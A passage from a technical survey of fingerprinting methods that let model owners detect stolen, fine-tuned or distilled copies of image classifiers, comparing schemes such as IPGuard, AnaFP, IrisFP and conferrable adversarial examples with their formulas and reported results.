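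*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured whether a student learns to ignore the same changes as its teacher. The researchers trained a teacher on pictures with randomly altered colours, so that it learned to ignore colour changes, and then distilled it without showing the student any altered colours. The teacher gave the same label to a picture and its recoloured version 92.5% of the time. A student trained normally did so 71.3% of the time, and a student that also matched the teacher's output probabilities did so 82.1% of the time, closing about half the gap. The gain largely disappeared when the teacher had not learned to ignore colour, so the student had picked up something specific to its teacher.

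Feature-matched pictures are tailored to one network's weights, unlike colour changes, which leave a picture recognisable. Adversarial examples are closer to feature-matched pictures in this respect, and distilled students inherited the teacher's response to them less strongly than its response to colour changes. Ojha and colleagues took adversarial examples that fooled a ResNet50 teacher and tried them on smaller networks. The examples fooled an independent network 44.2% of the time and distilled networks between 48% and 52% of the time. When the teacher was a vision transformer, whose architecture is quite different from the student's, distillation made almost no difference. These students also learned from the true labels, so a thief who trains only on the teacher's answers might end up with a closer copy.

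The method of distillation matters too. In *Knowledge Distillation Beyond Model Compression* (2020), adversarial examples made on the teacher transferred considerably less to students trained on its outputs than to students trained to reproduce its internal representation. An outsider with only query access has to train on outputs, so feature-matched pairs should work least well for detecting unauthorised distillation. Partly for this reason, tests for distillation compare the teacher's outputs directly with the student's, as Shi and colleagues do when they choose among candidate teachers for a student with public weights.

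If feature-matched pairs transfer to distilled students as weakly as those adversarial examples did, the matching proportion would be only four to eight percentage points higher than for an independent network. With 100 pairs and a proportion near one half, the standard error is about five points, so Chen's usual number of pairs would be too few to detect the difference reliably. The tester would need either several hundred more pairs or inputs that the search had selected because they transfer to distilled copies.

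## Adversarial queries placed near the decision boundary

A distilled student may contain none of its teacher's layers, but it is trained to give the teacher's answers on either side of the decision boundary. Boundary fingerprints rely on this. The owner searches for inputs just across the protected model's boundary, records its labels for them, and counts how many the suspect model labels the same way. The two models must use the same set of labels, so the test suits a rival's model for the same task better than a model adapted to a new task.

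### IPGuard

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *IPGuard*, published the first fingerprint of this kind. The owner takes a picture that the protected model labels $i$, chooses another label $j$ as the target, and changes the pixels to minimise

$$\max(0,\ Z_i - Z_j + k) + \max\left(0,\ \max_{h \neq i,j} Z_h - Z_i\right)$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit for label $i$. The first term reaches zero when label $j$ leads label $i$ by at least $k$. The second reaches zero when label $i$ is ahead of all the remaining labels. The protected model then labels the picture $j$, with $i$ in second place.

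Suppose $k = 3$, and a picture of a cat starts with logits of 5 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "ship". With "dog" as the target, the sum is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Once the search has changed the logits to 3, 6 and 1, the sum is zero and the search stops.

IPGuard is much faster than many adversarial attacks because it does not try to keep the change to the picture as small as possible. Cao and colleagues used it to make 100 inputs for CIFAR-10 in 38 seconds, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method that looks for the smallest change, took five and a half hours. The two sets of inputs worked about equally well as fingerprints.

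The fingerprint consists of 100 such pictures, and a suspect's score, called the matching rate, is the share of them that it labels the same way as the protected model. Using 10,000 pictures improved the results only negligibly. On CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues tested 15 altered copies of the protected model and 80 independent classifiers, 50 of them with the protected model's architecture. The fine-tuned and retrained copies matched on every picture. The lowest-scoring copy, which had lost seven sixteenths of the filters in most of its layers, still matched on 71%. No independent classifier matched on more than 9%.

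Any threshold between 9% and 71% separates the two groups perfectly, so the AUC is 1.0. It would also be 1.0 if the gap were a single percentage point, and a threshold in so narrow a gap could easily fail on the next model. Cao and colleagues therefore propose a measure that rewards a wide gap:

$$\text{ARUC} = \int_0^1 \min\{R(\theta),\ U(\theta)\}\, d\theta$$

Here $R(\theta)$ is the share of derived models that the test flags at threshold $\theta$, and $U(\theta)$ is the share of independent models that it does not flag. The measure is high only if both shares are high over a wide range of thresholds. IPGuard scored 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 1.00 on CIFAR-100 and 0.98 on ImageNet.

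All the altered copies in these tests started from the protected model's own weights. Cao and colleagues did not test model extraction, and they name distillation as one way a thief might evade detection. When other researchers tried IPGuard on distilled copies, it did little better than chance.

### Too close or too far

The number $k$ controls how far past the boundary each picture ends up. This distance affects both how well the fingerprint still matches altered copies of the model and how well it avoids matching independently trained models. Cao and colleagues also made fingerprints with two simpler attacks, each of which fails at one of these goals. The fast gradient sign method takes one large step and usually lands well past the boundary. Its iterative version takes small steps and stops as soon as the label changes. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results.

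| Method | Position of the inputs | Lowest matching rate, derived models | Highest matching rate, independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Far past the boundary | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Iterative gradient sign | Barely across | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| IPGuard | At a chosen margin $k$ | 0.71 | 0.09 |

Pruned copies still matched on inputs far past the decision boundary, but one independent network matched on more of these inputs than some of the copies did. Inputs barely across the boundary almost never fooled an independent model, but they also failed to identify most of the heavily pruned copies.

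As $k$ grows, the matching rates of both derived and independent models rise. The rates for derived models rise faster at first but more slowly later, so an intermediate value separates the two groups best. Cao and colleagues found this value by trying many on models of known origin. They used it for the whole fingerprint, although a safe margin for one image may be a poor choice for another.

### AnaFP: a distance for each picture

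In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, Yang and colleagues calculate a separate distance for each picture. Their scheme, AnaFP, starts from an anchor, a training picture $x$ that the protected model labels $y$ by a wide margin. For image classifiers, the logit for $y$ must be at least 8 above the next highest. Independent models are also likely to label such a picture $y$ with confidence.

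The owner then uses the Carlini–Wagner attack to find $d$, the smallest change to the anchor $x$ that alters the protected model's label. The query is $x + td$, where the stretch factor $t$ scales the change. At $t = 1$ the query is on the boundary, and at $t = 2$ it is twice as far from the anchor. The fingerprint pairs each query with the new label, $y^*$, that the protected model gives it.

A lower limit on $t$ comes from the need to survive alteration. Let $\epsilon$ be the most that a thief's changes can move any one logit at the query. At worst, the logit for $y^*$ falls by $\epsilon$ and the logit for $y$ rises by $\epsilon$. The altered copy therefore still prefers $y^*$ to $y$ if the protected model preferred it by more than $2\epsilon$. This lead is zero on the boundary and grows by about $c$ for each unit of distance beyond it, where $c$ is the length of the margin's gradient at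 the boundary point. (The shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle, which is also the direction in which the lead grows fastest.) The query is $(t-1)\|d\|$ past the boundary, so its lead is about $c(t-1)\|d\|$. This exceeds $2\epsilon$ when

$$t > 1 + \frac{2\epsilon}{c\|d\|}$$

The upper limit keeps independent models from matching. Let $m$ be the smallest margin by which any independent model labels the anchor $y$, and let $L$ be the most that its logits can change per unit of distance. The query is $t\|d\|$ from the anchor. On the way there, the logit for $y$ can fall by at most $Lt\|d\|$ and a rival's can rise by the same amount, so the margin shrinks by at most $2Lt\|d\|$. Every independent model keeps the label $y$, and so fails to match, as long as this is less than $m$. Together, the two limits give

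$$1 + \frac{2\epsilon}{c\|d\|} < t < \frac{m}{2L\|d\|}$$

For example, with $\|d\| = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.2$, $c = 4$, $m = 6$ and $L = 3$, the lower limit on $t$ is 1 + 0.4/2 = 1.2 and the upper limit is 6/3 = 2.0, so any $t$ between them works. If the thief's changes can move the logits by $\epsilon = 1.2$ instead, the lower limit rises to 1 + 2.4/2 = 2.2, which is above the upper limit, so this anchor yields no valid query.

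Multiplying both limits by $\|d\|$ shows when a valid query exists:

$$\|d\| + \frac{2\epsilon}{c} < \frac{m}{2L}$$

The left side is the distance to the protected model's boundary plus a safety distance to allow for the thief's alterations. The right side is the distance over which independent models are sure to keep their original answer. In the example, the left side is 0.6 when $\epsilon = 0.2$ and 1.1 when $\epsilon = 1.2$, while the right side is 1.0.

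The inequality also explains why the anchors need wide margins. Yang and colleagues got no valid queries from CIFAR-10 anchors on which the protected model's margin was below 2.5. Anchors with margins between 2.5 and 5 gave three, and those with margins above 5 gave 57.

AnaFP uses the value of $t$ within the interval that leaves the most room on both sides, which is 1.6 in the example. The search is slightly harder in practice because $\epsilon$ depends on the query's position, and therefore on $t$. Yang and colleagues try 500 values of $t$ for each anchor and discard the anchor if none satisfies both limits.

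### How much the interval guarantees

The constants $\epsilon$, $m$ and $L$ cover every possible derived and independent model, so no owner can measure them. Yang and colleagues estimate them on two small pools of models that they train themselves. One pool contains six derived models, some fine-tuned and some distilled, and the other contains six independent models with two architectures.

The worst-case values of $m$ and $L$ are too strict, even within these small pools. On CIFAR-10, no anchor gave a valid query even when Yang and colleagues set $m$ at the 20th percentile of the pool's margins and $L$ at the 80th percentile of its rates of change. They therefore use the median for both, which gives 56 queries and an AUC of 0.957. But then about half of the pool's independent networks have a smaller margin at the anchor than the formula assumes, and about half have logits that change faster.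 Relaxing the settings further, to the 90th percentile for $m$ and the 10th for $L$, produced 1,158 queries but lowered the AUC to 0.896.

The derivation has some gaps. The lead grows at the steady rate $c$ only close to the boundary, so the lower limit is an approximation. That limit also compares the new label only with the old one, but an altered copy could output a third label instead. Yang and colleagues measure $L$ between the anchor and the boundary point, although the query lies further out. In one respect the upper limit is stricter than necessary, because it requires independent models to keep the label $y$ when any label except $y^*$ would clear them. The interval is a sensible way to choose queries, but it doesn't guarantee how a new suspect model will label them.

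### What AnaFP catches

For each task, Yang and colleagues tested the fingerprint on 120 derived and 120 independent models, none of them from the pools. The protected models were a ResNet-18 for each of the two CIFAR datasets and a simpler network for MNIST. The table gives the AUC for each of the six main types of alteration and for pruning followed by distillation.

| Alteration | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
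|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 1.000 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| Added noise, then fine-tuning | 0.978 | 0.957 | 1.000 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.989 | 0.956 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial training | 0.983 | 0.930 | 0.987 |
| Distillation | 0.756 | 0.596 | 0.792 |
| Pruning, then distillation | 0.689 | 0.574 | 0.788 |

AnaFP's result for adversarial training is impressive. None of the six other schemes compared scored above 0.783 against adversarially trained copies on CIFAR-10. AnaFP's queries had not been tuned to this alteration, because its pool of derived models contained no such copy.

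AnaFP is less reliable at detecting distilled models. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 80% of the distilled copies but also 22% of the independent models, and on CIFAR-100 it was not far above chance. The overall AUC of 0.957 for CIFAR-10 barely reflects this weakness, since distilled copies made up only a sixth of the derived models. The conditions also favoured the tester, because the students learned from the teacher's full probabilities and the pool included distilled copies made in the same way.

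Yang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to the largest logit shift in the pool, which included distilled copies. If the lower limit were exact and covered every rival label, each query would have worked on all six models in the pool. New distilled copies evidently differ from the protected model in ways that six examples don't capture. Unlike a fine-tuned copy, a distilled student learns its boundary from scratch, and its training data may not have included the teacher's output for any input like $x + td$.

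### One change for many pictures

A single query tests only the piece of boundary next to it. Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that extraction may redraw such a piece even when the boundary as a whole keeps its general shape. They therefore use a universal adversarial perturbation, which is one fixed change $v$ that alters a model's answer on almost any picture. Formally, $v$ has a limited size, $\|v\| \leq \xi$, and satisfies

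$$\Pr_x\left[f(x + v) \neq f(x)\right] \geq 1 - \delta$$

for some small $\delta$, where $f(x)$ here means the label. To work on so many pictures, $v$ has to point across the boundary in many places at once.

A model has many such perturbations, and they lie mostly in a small set of directions. Peng and colleagues computed them for a protected model trained on Fashion-MNIST, for copies extracted from it, and for independent networks trained on the same data. By their measure, the copies' directions differed from the protected model's about a third as much as the independent networks' did.

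Computing a suspect's perturbations would require its weights, so the owner tests the protected model's $v$ on the suspect instead. For $n$ pictures, the owner sends each one with and without $v$ and records the outputs:

$$\left[f(x_1),\ f(x_1 + v),\ \dots,\ f(x_n),\ f(x_n + v)\right]$$

In this list, $f$ is the full set of output probabilities. If the suspect model has inherited the protected model's directions, adding $v$ should sharply reduce its confidence in its original answers. Peng and colleagues sort the training pictures into $n$ clusters by their last-layer representations and take one picture from each cluster to cover as much of the boundary as possible.

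One method trains a separate network, the encoder, to turn each model's list of outputs into a point in an abstract space, instead of counting matching labels. The owner makes extracted copies of the protected model and independent networks to provide the training examples. Contrastive learning then moves the copies' points towards the protected model's and the independent networks' points away from it. The suspect's score is the cosine similarity between its point and the protected model's, which is high when the two lie in nearly the same direction from the origin.

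Peng and colleagues report that 20 fingerprints are enough to detect a copy with more than 99.99% confidence. Yang and colleagues got much weaker results when they tested the method on their own distilled copies. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.679, and it flagged 73% of the copies and 30% of the independent models. On CIFAR-100, its AUC was 0.598, about the same as AnaFP's.

The method needs probabilities, so in this form it doesn't work on a suspect that returns only labels. All the queries also share the same pattern $v$, and *United We Stand, Divided We Fall* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a thief who learns $v$ can subtract it. The pattern may not be hard to learn, because the owner sends every picture both with and without it.

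### Trajectories across several boundaries

Xu and colleagues replace the single query with a trajectory, a chain of pictures that starts in one class and crosses into others. Each picture comes from the one before:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - s_i \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla \mathcal{L}(f, x_i, y_{\text{target}})\right)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the protected model gives the picture the target label, so each step, of size $s_i$, moves the picture towards that label. If a thief's fine-tuning shifts the boundary slightly, only the labels of pictures near the crossing change, and the rest of the chain still matches.

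Xu and colleagues adjust the step sizes until each chain's label changes exactly at step $l$, because with steps of a fixed size, some chains would cross the boundary at once and others would take hundreds of queries. They shrink all the steps if a chain crosses too early and enlarge them if it crosses too late. They also push each step towards 0.9 times the size of the one before, so that the pictures lie closer together near the boundary. They then repeat the steps in reverse order on the far side, which gives $2l$ pictures for each crossing.

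Each crossing starts where the previous one ended and heads towards another class. Trajectories that crossed only one boundary could do worse than the universal perturbations, because unrelated models can resemble each other along one boundary. Performance improved greatly as the number of classes on the trajectory rose from two to six.

The suspect's mutation rate on a trajectory is the share of the trajectory's pictures that the suspect labels differently from the protected model. A trajectory matches if this rate is below 0.5, and the suspect's final score is the share of trajectories that match. Xu and colleagues describe 0.5 as equivalent to random guessing, but this is true only with two classes; with ten, random guessing would give a mutation rate of about 0.9. The threshold still worked well on CIFAR-10, where the average mutation rate was at most 0.394 for every type of derived model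 and at least 0.714 for every type of independent model.

The scheme separated the two groups perfectly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and its AUC on ImageNet was 0.96. The derived models in the main CIFAR-10 test came from fine-tuning, pruning and adversarial training. Xu and colleagues tested extraction separately, with three published attacks, and reported an F1 score, which combines the share of true matches found with the share of reported matches that are correct. On CIFAR-100, the score was 0.90 and 0.93 for two of the attacks and 0.67 for the third, which uses no real pictures and only the protected model's labels. On ImageNet, the scores were 0.83, 0.86 and 0.58. Universal perturbations came second every time. An owner cannot tell from these F1 scores how many independent models the test would wrongly flag.

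In Yang and colleagues' tests, trajectories reached an AUC of 0.660 on distilled CIFAR-10 copies and 0.561 on CIFAR-100. Trajectories also require many queries. For CIFAR-100, Xu and colleagues used 4,000 queries to make 100 trajectories, with ten crossings of four pictures each.

### IrisFP: where the boundaries meet

Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IrisFP*, place their queries near a point where all the classes meet. They choose a target label and change a picture until the protected model's probabilities come close to

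$$p(y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{C} + b & \text{for the target label} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1 - (1/C + b)}{C - 1} & \text{for every other label} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $b$ sets the size of the lead. With ten classes and $b = 0.2$, the target gets a probability of 0.3 and each of the other nine gets about 0.078. A query near a single boundary might also give its top label 0.3, but the runner-up could then have 0.28, and a tiny alteration would reverse them. Sharing the remaining probability equally gives the top label a larger lead without moving the query deep into its territory. The cost is that nine labels, and not just one, are now within reach of overtaking it.

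Geng and colleagues use each of these pictures as a seed. They make four copies of it and alter each one slightly, aiming for a randomly chosen label, which gives a group of five nearly identical pictures. The protected model might label them "cat", "ship", "frog", "truck" and "deer". An independent model will tend to give such similar pictures the same label, so it can match the protected model on only one of the five.

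Geng and colleagues then test every group on nine derived and nine independent models that they have trained themselves. The derived ones are fine-tuned, distilled and adversarially trained copies. For each group of pictures, they calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the matching rate among the derived models ($D$) and the independent models ($I$), and rank the groups by an effect size known as Cohen's $d$:

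$$\frac{\mu_D - \mu_I}{\sqrt{(\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_I^2)/2}}$$

The method keeps the 40 groups of five pictures with the largest effect sizes, which makes 200 queries. Each group's threshold is a weighted average of the mean match rates for derived and independent models, and it lies nearer the mean with the smaller standard deviation. For example, if derived models average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and independent models average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect size is about 3.8 and the threshold is 0.4, so a suspect must match on at least two of the five pictures. The final score is the share of groups on which the suspect reaches the threshold.

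For a protected ResNet-18, IrisFP's AUC on distilled copies was 0.927 on CIFAR-100 and 0.853 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly behind the best older scheme. The CIFAR-100 figure is much higher than AnaFP's 0.596, but the two papers used different test models, and the older schemes also did better in the newer tests. On distilled CIFAR-100 copies, trajectories scored 0.561 in Yang's experiments and 0.899 in Geng's, while universal perturbations scored 0.598 and 0.709. IrisFP therefore led trajectories by less than 0.03 in Geng's experiments, which did not include AnaFP.

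The two papers differ even more on adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Trajectories had an AUC of 0.742 against it in Yang's tests but 0.025 in Geng's, where the adversarially trained copies almost always matched less often than the independent models did. IrisFP scored 0.929 in the same test, but only 0.545 on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes. Results from different papers can't be compared directly.

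Geng and colleagues also removed parts of their scheme to see what each one contributed. On CIFAR-10, the seeds alone had an AUC of 0.691, below the 0.799 that trajectories reached in the same experiments. Keeping only the best seeds raised the AUC to 0.748. Groups of five, again with selection, reached 0.812, and adding separate thresholds brought the full scheme to 0.893. Placing queries where the boundaries meet was therefore not enough to match trajectories. Much of the improvement came from testing the queries on models of known origin, including distilled copies, and keeping those that distinguished stolen models from independent ones.

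## Queries that carry over only to distilled copies

IrisFP makes its queries first and then tests them on derived and independent models. An older scheme uses both kinds of model during the search, so each adjustment to an image takes account of their outputs. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) developed it in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* to detect extraction and distillation. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made on one model also fools others. The scheme searches for "conferrable" examples, which transfer to copies of the protected model but not to independent models.

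### How a copy picks up its teacher's mistakes

Suppose a classifier takes a single number and should answer "cat" below 5 and "dog" above it. The protected model learned a boundary at 5.6, so it wrongly answers "cat" between 5 and 5.6. A thief sends it the inputs 4, 5.2, 5.5, 5.7 and 7 and trains a copy on the answers. The first three answers are "cat" and the last two are "dog", so the copy has to put its boundary between 5.5 and 5.7, and it repeats most of the error. An independent model trained on the true labels makes different mistakes. Its boundary might be at 4.8. For the input 5.4, the protected model and the copy both answer "cat" and the independent model answers "dog".

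How much the copy inherits depends on which inputs the thief sent to the original model. A thief who had sent only 4 and 7 would have learned nothing about the error, and the copy's boundary could be anywhere between those two inputs.

An adversarial example exploits the same kind of error, where the boundary passes unusually close to an ordinary picture. Attackers already used copies to find such places. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, expected that adversarial examples made on a near-exact extracted copy would fool the original almost every time. To fingerprint a model, its owner instead makes adversarial examples on the original and checks whether they fool a suspected copy.

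Most distilled students copy their teacher much less closely than that. Ojha and colleagues found that they inherit very little of the teacher's response to typical adversarial examples, so the owner has to search for unusual ones.

### The conferrability score

For an input $x$ and a wrong label $t$, let $S$ be the share of copies that give $x$ the label $t$, and let $I$ be the share of independent models that do. The conferrability score is

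$$C(x, t) = S(x, t)\,\bigl(1 - I(x, t)\bigr)$$

An input that fools 85% of the copies and 42% of the independent models scores 0.85 × 0.58, or 0.493. A stronger attack might produce an input that fools 98% of the copies but also 75% of the independent models, which would score only 0.98 × 0.25, or 0.245.

To calculate the score, the owner needs models of known origin. Lukas and colleagues train 18 copies on the protected model's answers and 18 independent models on the true labels. A share such as 15 out of 18 changes only in jumps, so a gradient-based search can't use it. They therefore replace the two shares with the average probability each group gives to the label, which changes smoothly with the pixels. The 36 networks share a single input and act as one large network that outputs a score for every label.

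The search starts from an ordinary picture $x$ and makes a small change to it. In outline, it looks for the altered picture $x'$ that minimises

$$-\alpha \log \max_t C(x', t)\; -\; \beta\, H\bigl(f(x), f(x')\bigr)\; +\; \gamma\, H\bigl(f(x'), S(x')\bigr)$$

Here $f$ gives the protected model's output probabilities, $S(x')$ now stands for the copies' average probabilities, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The cross-entropy $H$ is small when two sets of probabilities agree. The $\alpha$ term rewards a high score for the top-scoring label. The $\beta$ term pushes the protected model away from its original answer, and the $\gamma$ term pulls the copies' answers towards the protected model's. Without the $\gamma$ term, the search could end on a picture where the copies make a mistake that the protected model does not.

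Lukas and colleagues keep only the pictures that score at least 0.95. When the score is calculated by counting labels, failing to fool even one copy lowers it to 17/18, or 0.944, so a picture passes only if it fools all 18 copies and none of the independent models.

The test, like IPGuard's, compares the suspect model's matching rate with a threshold. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, rebuilt the scheme with 100 queries and measured the range in which that threshold could be set. On CIFAR-10, the highest matching rate among independent models was 28% and the lowest among extracted copies was 87%. The two figures were 14% and 46% on ten classes from ImageNet, and only 21% and 36% on a collection of celebrity faces. These copies should have been easy to catch, because they were made by fine-tuning the protected model on its own answers.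 Liu, Zhang and colleagues also showed that a dishonest accuser who leaves the independent models out of the search gets queries that unrelated models also match.

### The cost of 36 extra models

The extra training is practical on CIFAR-10. Liu, Zhang and colleagues needed 18 minutes to train one independent model on a single graphics processor, so 36 models would take almost 11 hours. Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, timed the whole procedure in their own experiments at just over seven hours, compared with less than eight minutes for IPGuard.

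The fingerprint is prohibitively expensive for a large model. If the copies and the independent models are as big as the protected model, the fingerprint costs roughly 36 times as much as training the protected model. An owner who spent $5 million on training would have to spend about $180 million more. Smaller networks would be cheaper to train, but queries tuned on them may not work on large ones. The owner could reuse the independent models to fingerprint another model with the same task, but would have to train new copies. Peng and colleagues also object to the search for queries, which calculates gradients through all of these networks. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge the cost as a limitation.

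Recent schemes use fewer models. AnaFP trains twelve and IrisFP eighteen, and neither optimises its queries through all of them at once. Conferrable examples had used both altered copies and independent models for years before Geng and colleagues said that earlier fingerprints based on adversarial examples ignored both when making their queries.

LiteGuard optimises its queries on both groups, but most of its models are snapshots that the owner saves during training runs. For CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues saved one every 20 epochs (passes through the training data) over the last third of a 600-epoch run. The snapshots differ enough from the finished model to be useful, and saving them takes almost no extra computation. MetaV, an older scheme, also optimises its queries on both groups. On a task that predicts properties of molecules, LiteGuard with five trained models in each group reached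 an AUC of 0.944, nearly as high as MetaV's with 30.

However, a snapshot of the protected model comes from the same training run, while a distilled student learns from the protected model's answers. An owner who cares mainly about distillation therefore probably still has to train some students.

### Results on unseen copies

Lukas and colleagues tested their queries, called conferrable examples, on ten copies and ten independent models that they had not used in the search for those queries. The copies were new networks trained on the protected model's answers. Conferrable examples separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard. They also identified copies that had a different architecture from the protected model, and copies made with three published extraction methods, including one from Jagielski and colleagues.

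Individual queries had near-perfect scores on the 36 networks used to make them but averaged only about 0.49 on unseen networks. The search had evidently exploited quirks of the original 36.

The test can still separate the groups because it adds up many queries. If copies match on 85% of the queries and independent models on 42%, a single match is weak evidence of copying. Over 100 queries, a copy should match about 85 times and an independent model about 42 times, and each count varies by only about five by chance if the answers are unrelated to one another. Differences between models add variation. Some independent models matched on more than half of the queries, so the threshold has to be well above 50%.

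Ten independent models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. A test that flags none of the ten could still have a false positive rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

A thief who could recognise the queries would answer them at random. Lukas and colleagues tested whether a detector of adversarial examples could pick them out. When the changes to the pictures were small, the detector's AUC was 0.67, meaning it rated a fingerprint query as more suspicious than an ordinary picture about two times in three. A thief who relied on this detector would either miss many of the queries or give random answers to many ordinary customers.

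Guan and colleagues later tested the scheme on a more varied set of models. They gave half the training data to the owner and half to the thief. They trained copies and independent models with four architectures, five networks of each. The table shows the AUC for three kinds of extracted copy.

| Copies | IPGuard, CIFAR-10 | Conferrable, CIFAR-10 | IPGuard, Tiny-ImageNet | Conferrable, Tiny-ImageNet |
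|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Trained on probabilities | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Trained on labels, then adversarially | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Conferrable examples still did better than IPGuard on ordinary extracted copies, but by a much smaller margin, and on CIFAR-10 they no longer perfectly separated copies from independent models. This is partly because some architectures resist adversarial examples better than others, so a copy with a resistant architecture can match the source model's answers less often than an independent model with a fragile one. The perfect separation in the original paper therefore depended partly on which models it tested.

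### How a thief can break the inheritance

Adversarial training is the most effective way to evade detection. When Lukas and colleagues trained copies adversarially from scratch, the matching rate fell to about 15%. That is lower than the rate for many independent models, so any threshold low enough to catch these copies would also flag those models.

Guan and colleagues show how a thief can do this without any true labels. The thief trains the copy $g$ to minimise

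$$\sum_x \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \ell\bigl(g(x + \delta),\ f(x)\bigr)$$

where $f(x)$ is the protected model's answer for the unaltered picture, $\ell$ measures the copy's error, and $\delta$ is the worst small change that the thief can find. The copy learns to give the same answer for a picture and for every slightly altered version of it. A fingerprint query is also a slightly altered picture. The protected model changes its answer for the query, whereas the copy has learned to keep the original one, and the test counts that as a mismatch. The copy therefore inherits the protected model's answers for ordinary pictures without its weakness to small changes.

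On CIFAR-10, copies that Guan and colleagues trained to escape detection in this way were 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points less accurate than ordinary extracted copies, a loss some thieves would accept.

Other schemes have done far better against adversarial training, including AnaFP and LiteGuard, which had an AUC of 0.980 on CIFAR-100. But the copies in those tests were made by adversarially fine-tuning the protected model's weights. A copy trained only on the protected model's answers doesn't inherit weights that could reveal its origin, so the later results don't overturn this failure. In the AnaFP paper, Yang and colleagues still describe adversarial training as a unique threat to fingerprints of this type.

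True labels weaken the fingerprint by correcting the errors it relies on. In the example with cats and dogs, a thief who knew that 5.2 and 5.5 were really dogs would move the copy's boundary below 5.2, and the copy would then answer "dog" for the query at 5.4. Lukas and colleagues found that the fingerprint weakened when the thief had many true labels. Such a thief has less reason to copy the model, though, since avoiding the work of labelling was much of the attraction.

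Transfer learning also weakened the fingerprint, but only when the thief had access to the owner's dataset. This is probably because a model labels its own training pictures almost perfectly, so those labels contain hardly any mistakes for a copy to inherit, while its labels for new pictures contain many. If the thief moves the model to a task with different labels, the test cannot work, and neither can any other boundary fingerprint. When Guan and colleagues instead moved a CIFAR-10 model to distorted pictures of the same ten classes, conferrable examples still had an AUC of 1.00.

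Guan and colleagues also looked for inherited mistakes on unaltered pictures. The owner distils a few copies and picks out pictures that the protected model and all the copies get wrong. Adversarial training doesn't remove these mistakes, because the thief still teaches the copy the protected model's answers for unaltered pictures. Instead of counting matching labels, the test measures how similar each model's answers to different pictures are, then compares those similarities between models. Its AUC for adversarially trained copies was 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 0.52 and 0.78 for conferrable examples, which depend on small, carefully chosen changes to the pictures.

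### When students inherit errors

Lukas and colleagues assumed that students inherit their teacher's errors, and showed that queries built on this assumption worked. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) measured this inheritance in more than 4,000 networks for images, sound and text. They compared each student with control networks that had the same starting weights but no teacher. When students became substantially more like their teacher, their agreement with it usually increased more on its wrong answers than on its right ones.

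But sometimes the students inherited almost nothing. On Tiny-ImageNet, the students of a teacher that got 99.98% of its training pictures right repeated its errors only about 0.2 percentage points more often than the controls did. Mason-Williams and colleagues then trained a teacher on randomly altered versions of the pictures. It got only 84% of its training pictures right but did slightly better than the first teacher on new ones, and its students repeated its errors about 12 points more often than the controls did. A teacher that fits its training labels almost perfectly gives the students nearly the same answers as the true labels, so distillation on those pictures is hardly different from ordinary training.

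How much a student inherits also depends on chance in the teacher's training. On photographs of house numbers, three teachers differed only in their random seed. The one that fitted its training data least closely passed on the most, while the one that fitted it best passed on almost nothing. Two owners who train their models the same way could therefore end up with models that are not equally easy to fingerprint. Raising the distillation temperature also reduced the inheritance, which gives a thief with access to the teacher's probabilities another way to make the copy harder to trace.

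These students learned from the same pictures as their teachers and partly from the true labels, but a thief usually has other pictures and no labels. The teacher with the near-perfect training score was wrong on about 39% of new pictures, so a copy trained on its answers to new pictures would have many errors to learn. The 0.2-point figure probably understates what such a copy would inherit. That figure is also for ordinary test pictures, while conferrable examples rely on adversarial weaknesses, which copies inherit less reliably.

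Distilled image models remain hard to detect in the newest tests. For distilled CIFAR-100 copies, Yang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.58 for IPGuard, 0.79 for LiteGuard and 0.82 for trajectories. They did not include conferrable examples. Language models also show signs of inheriting fingerprints. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), the AUC for one model rose from 0.31 to 0.88 after it trained on a teacher's ordinary answers.

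How well distilled copies can be detected seems to depend heavily on the type of output. LiteGuard's AUC for distilled copies was 0.99 for a network that generates rows of housing data and for one that generates weather records, but only 0.53, close to chance, for one that predicts a property of proteins. The protein model returns a single number, which is close to the true value if the model is accurate, so a student can learn little from it about the teacher's particular errors. A generated record contains many numbers, and each can carry some trace of the teacher.

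## Queries synthesised from an open-weight suspect

Most of the schemes so far use the protected model's weights to make queries. Shi and colleagues designed their test for the reverse case, in which the tester has the student's weights but can only query the candidate teachers. The tester also does not know the distillation method and has none of the models' training data.

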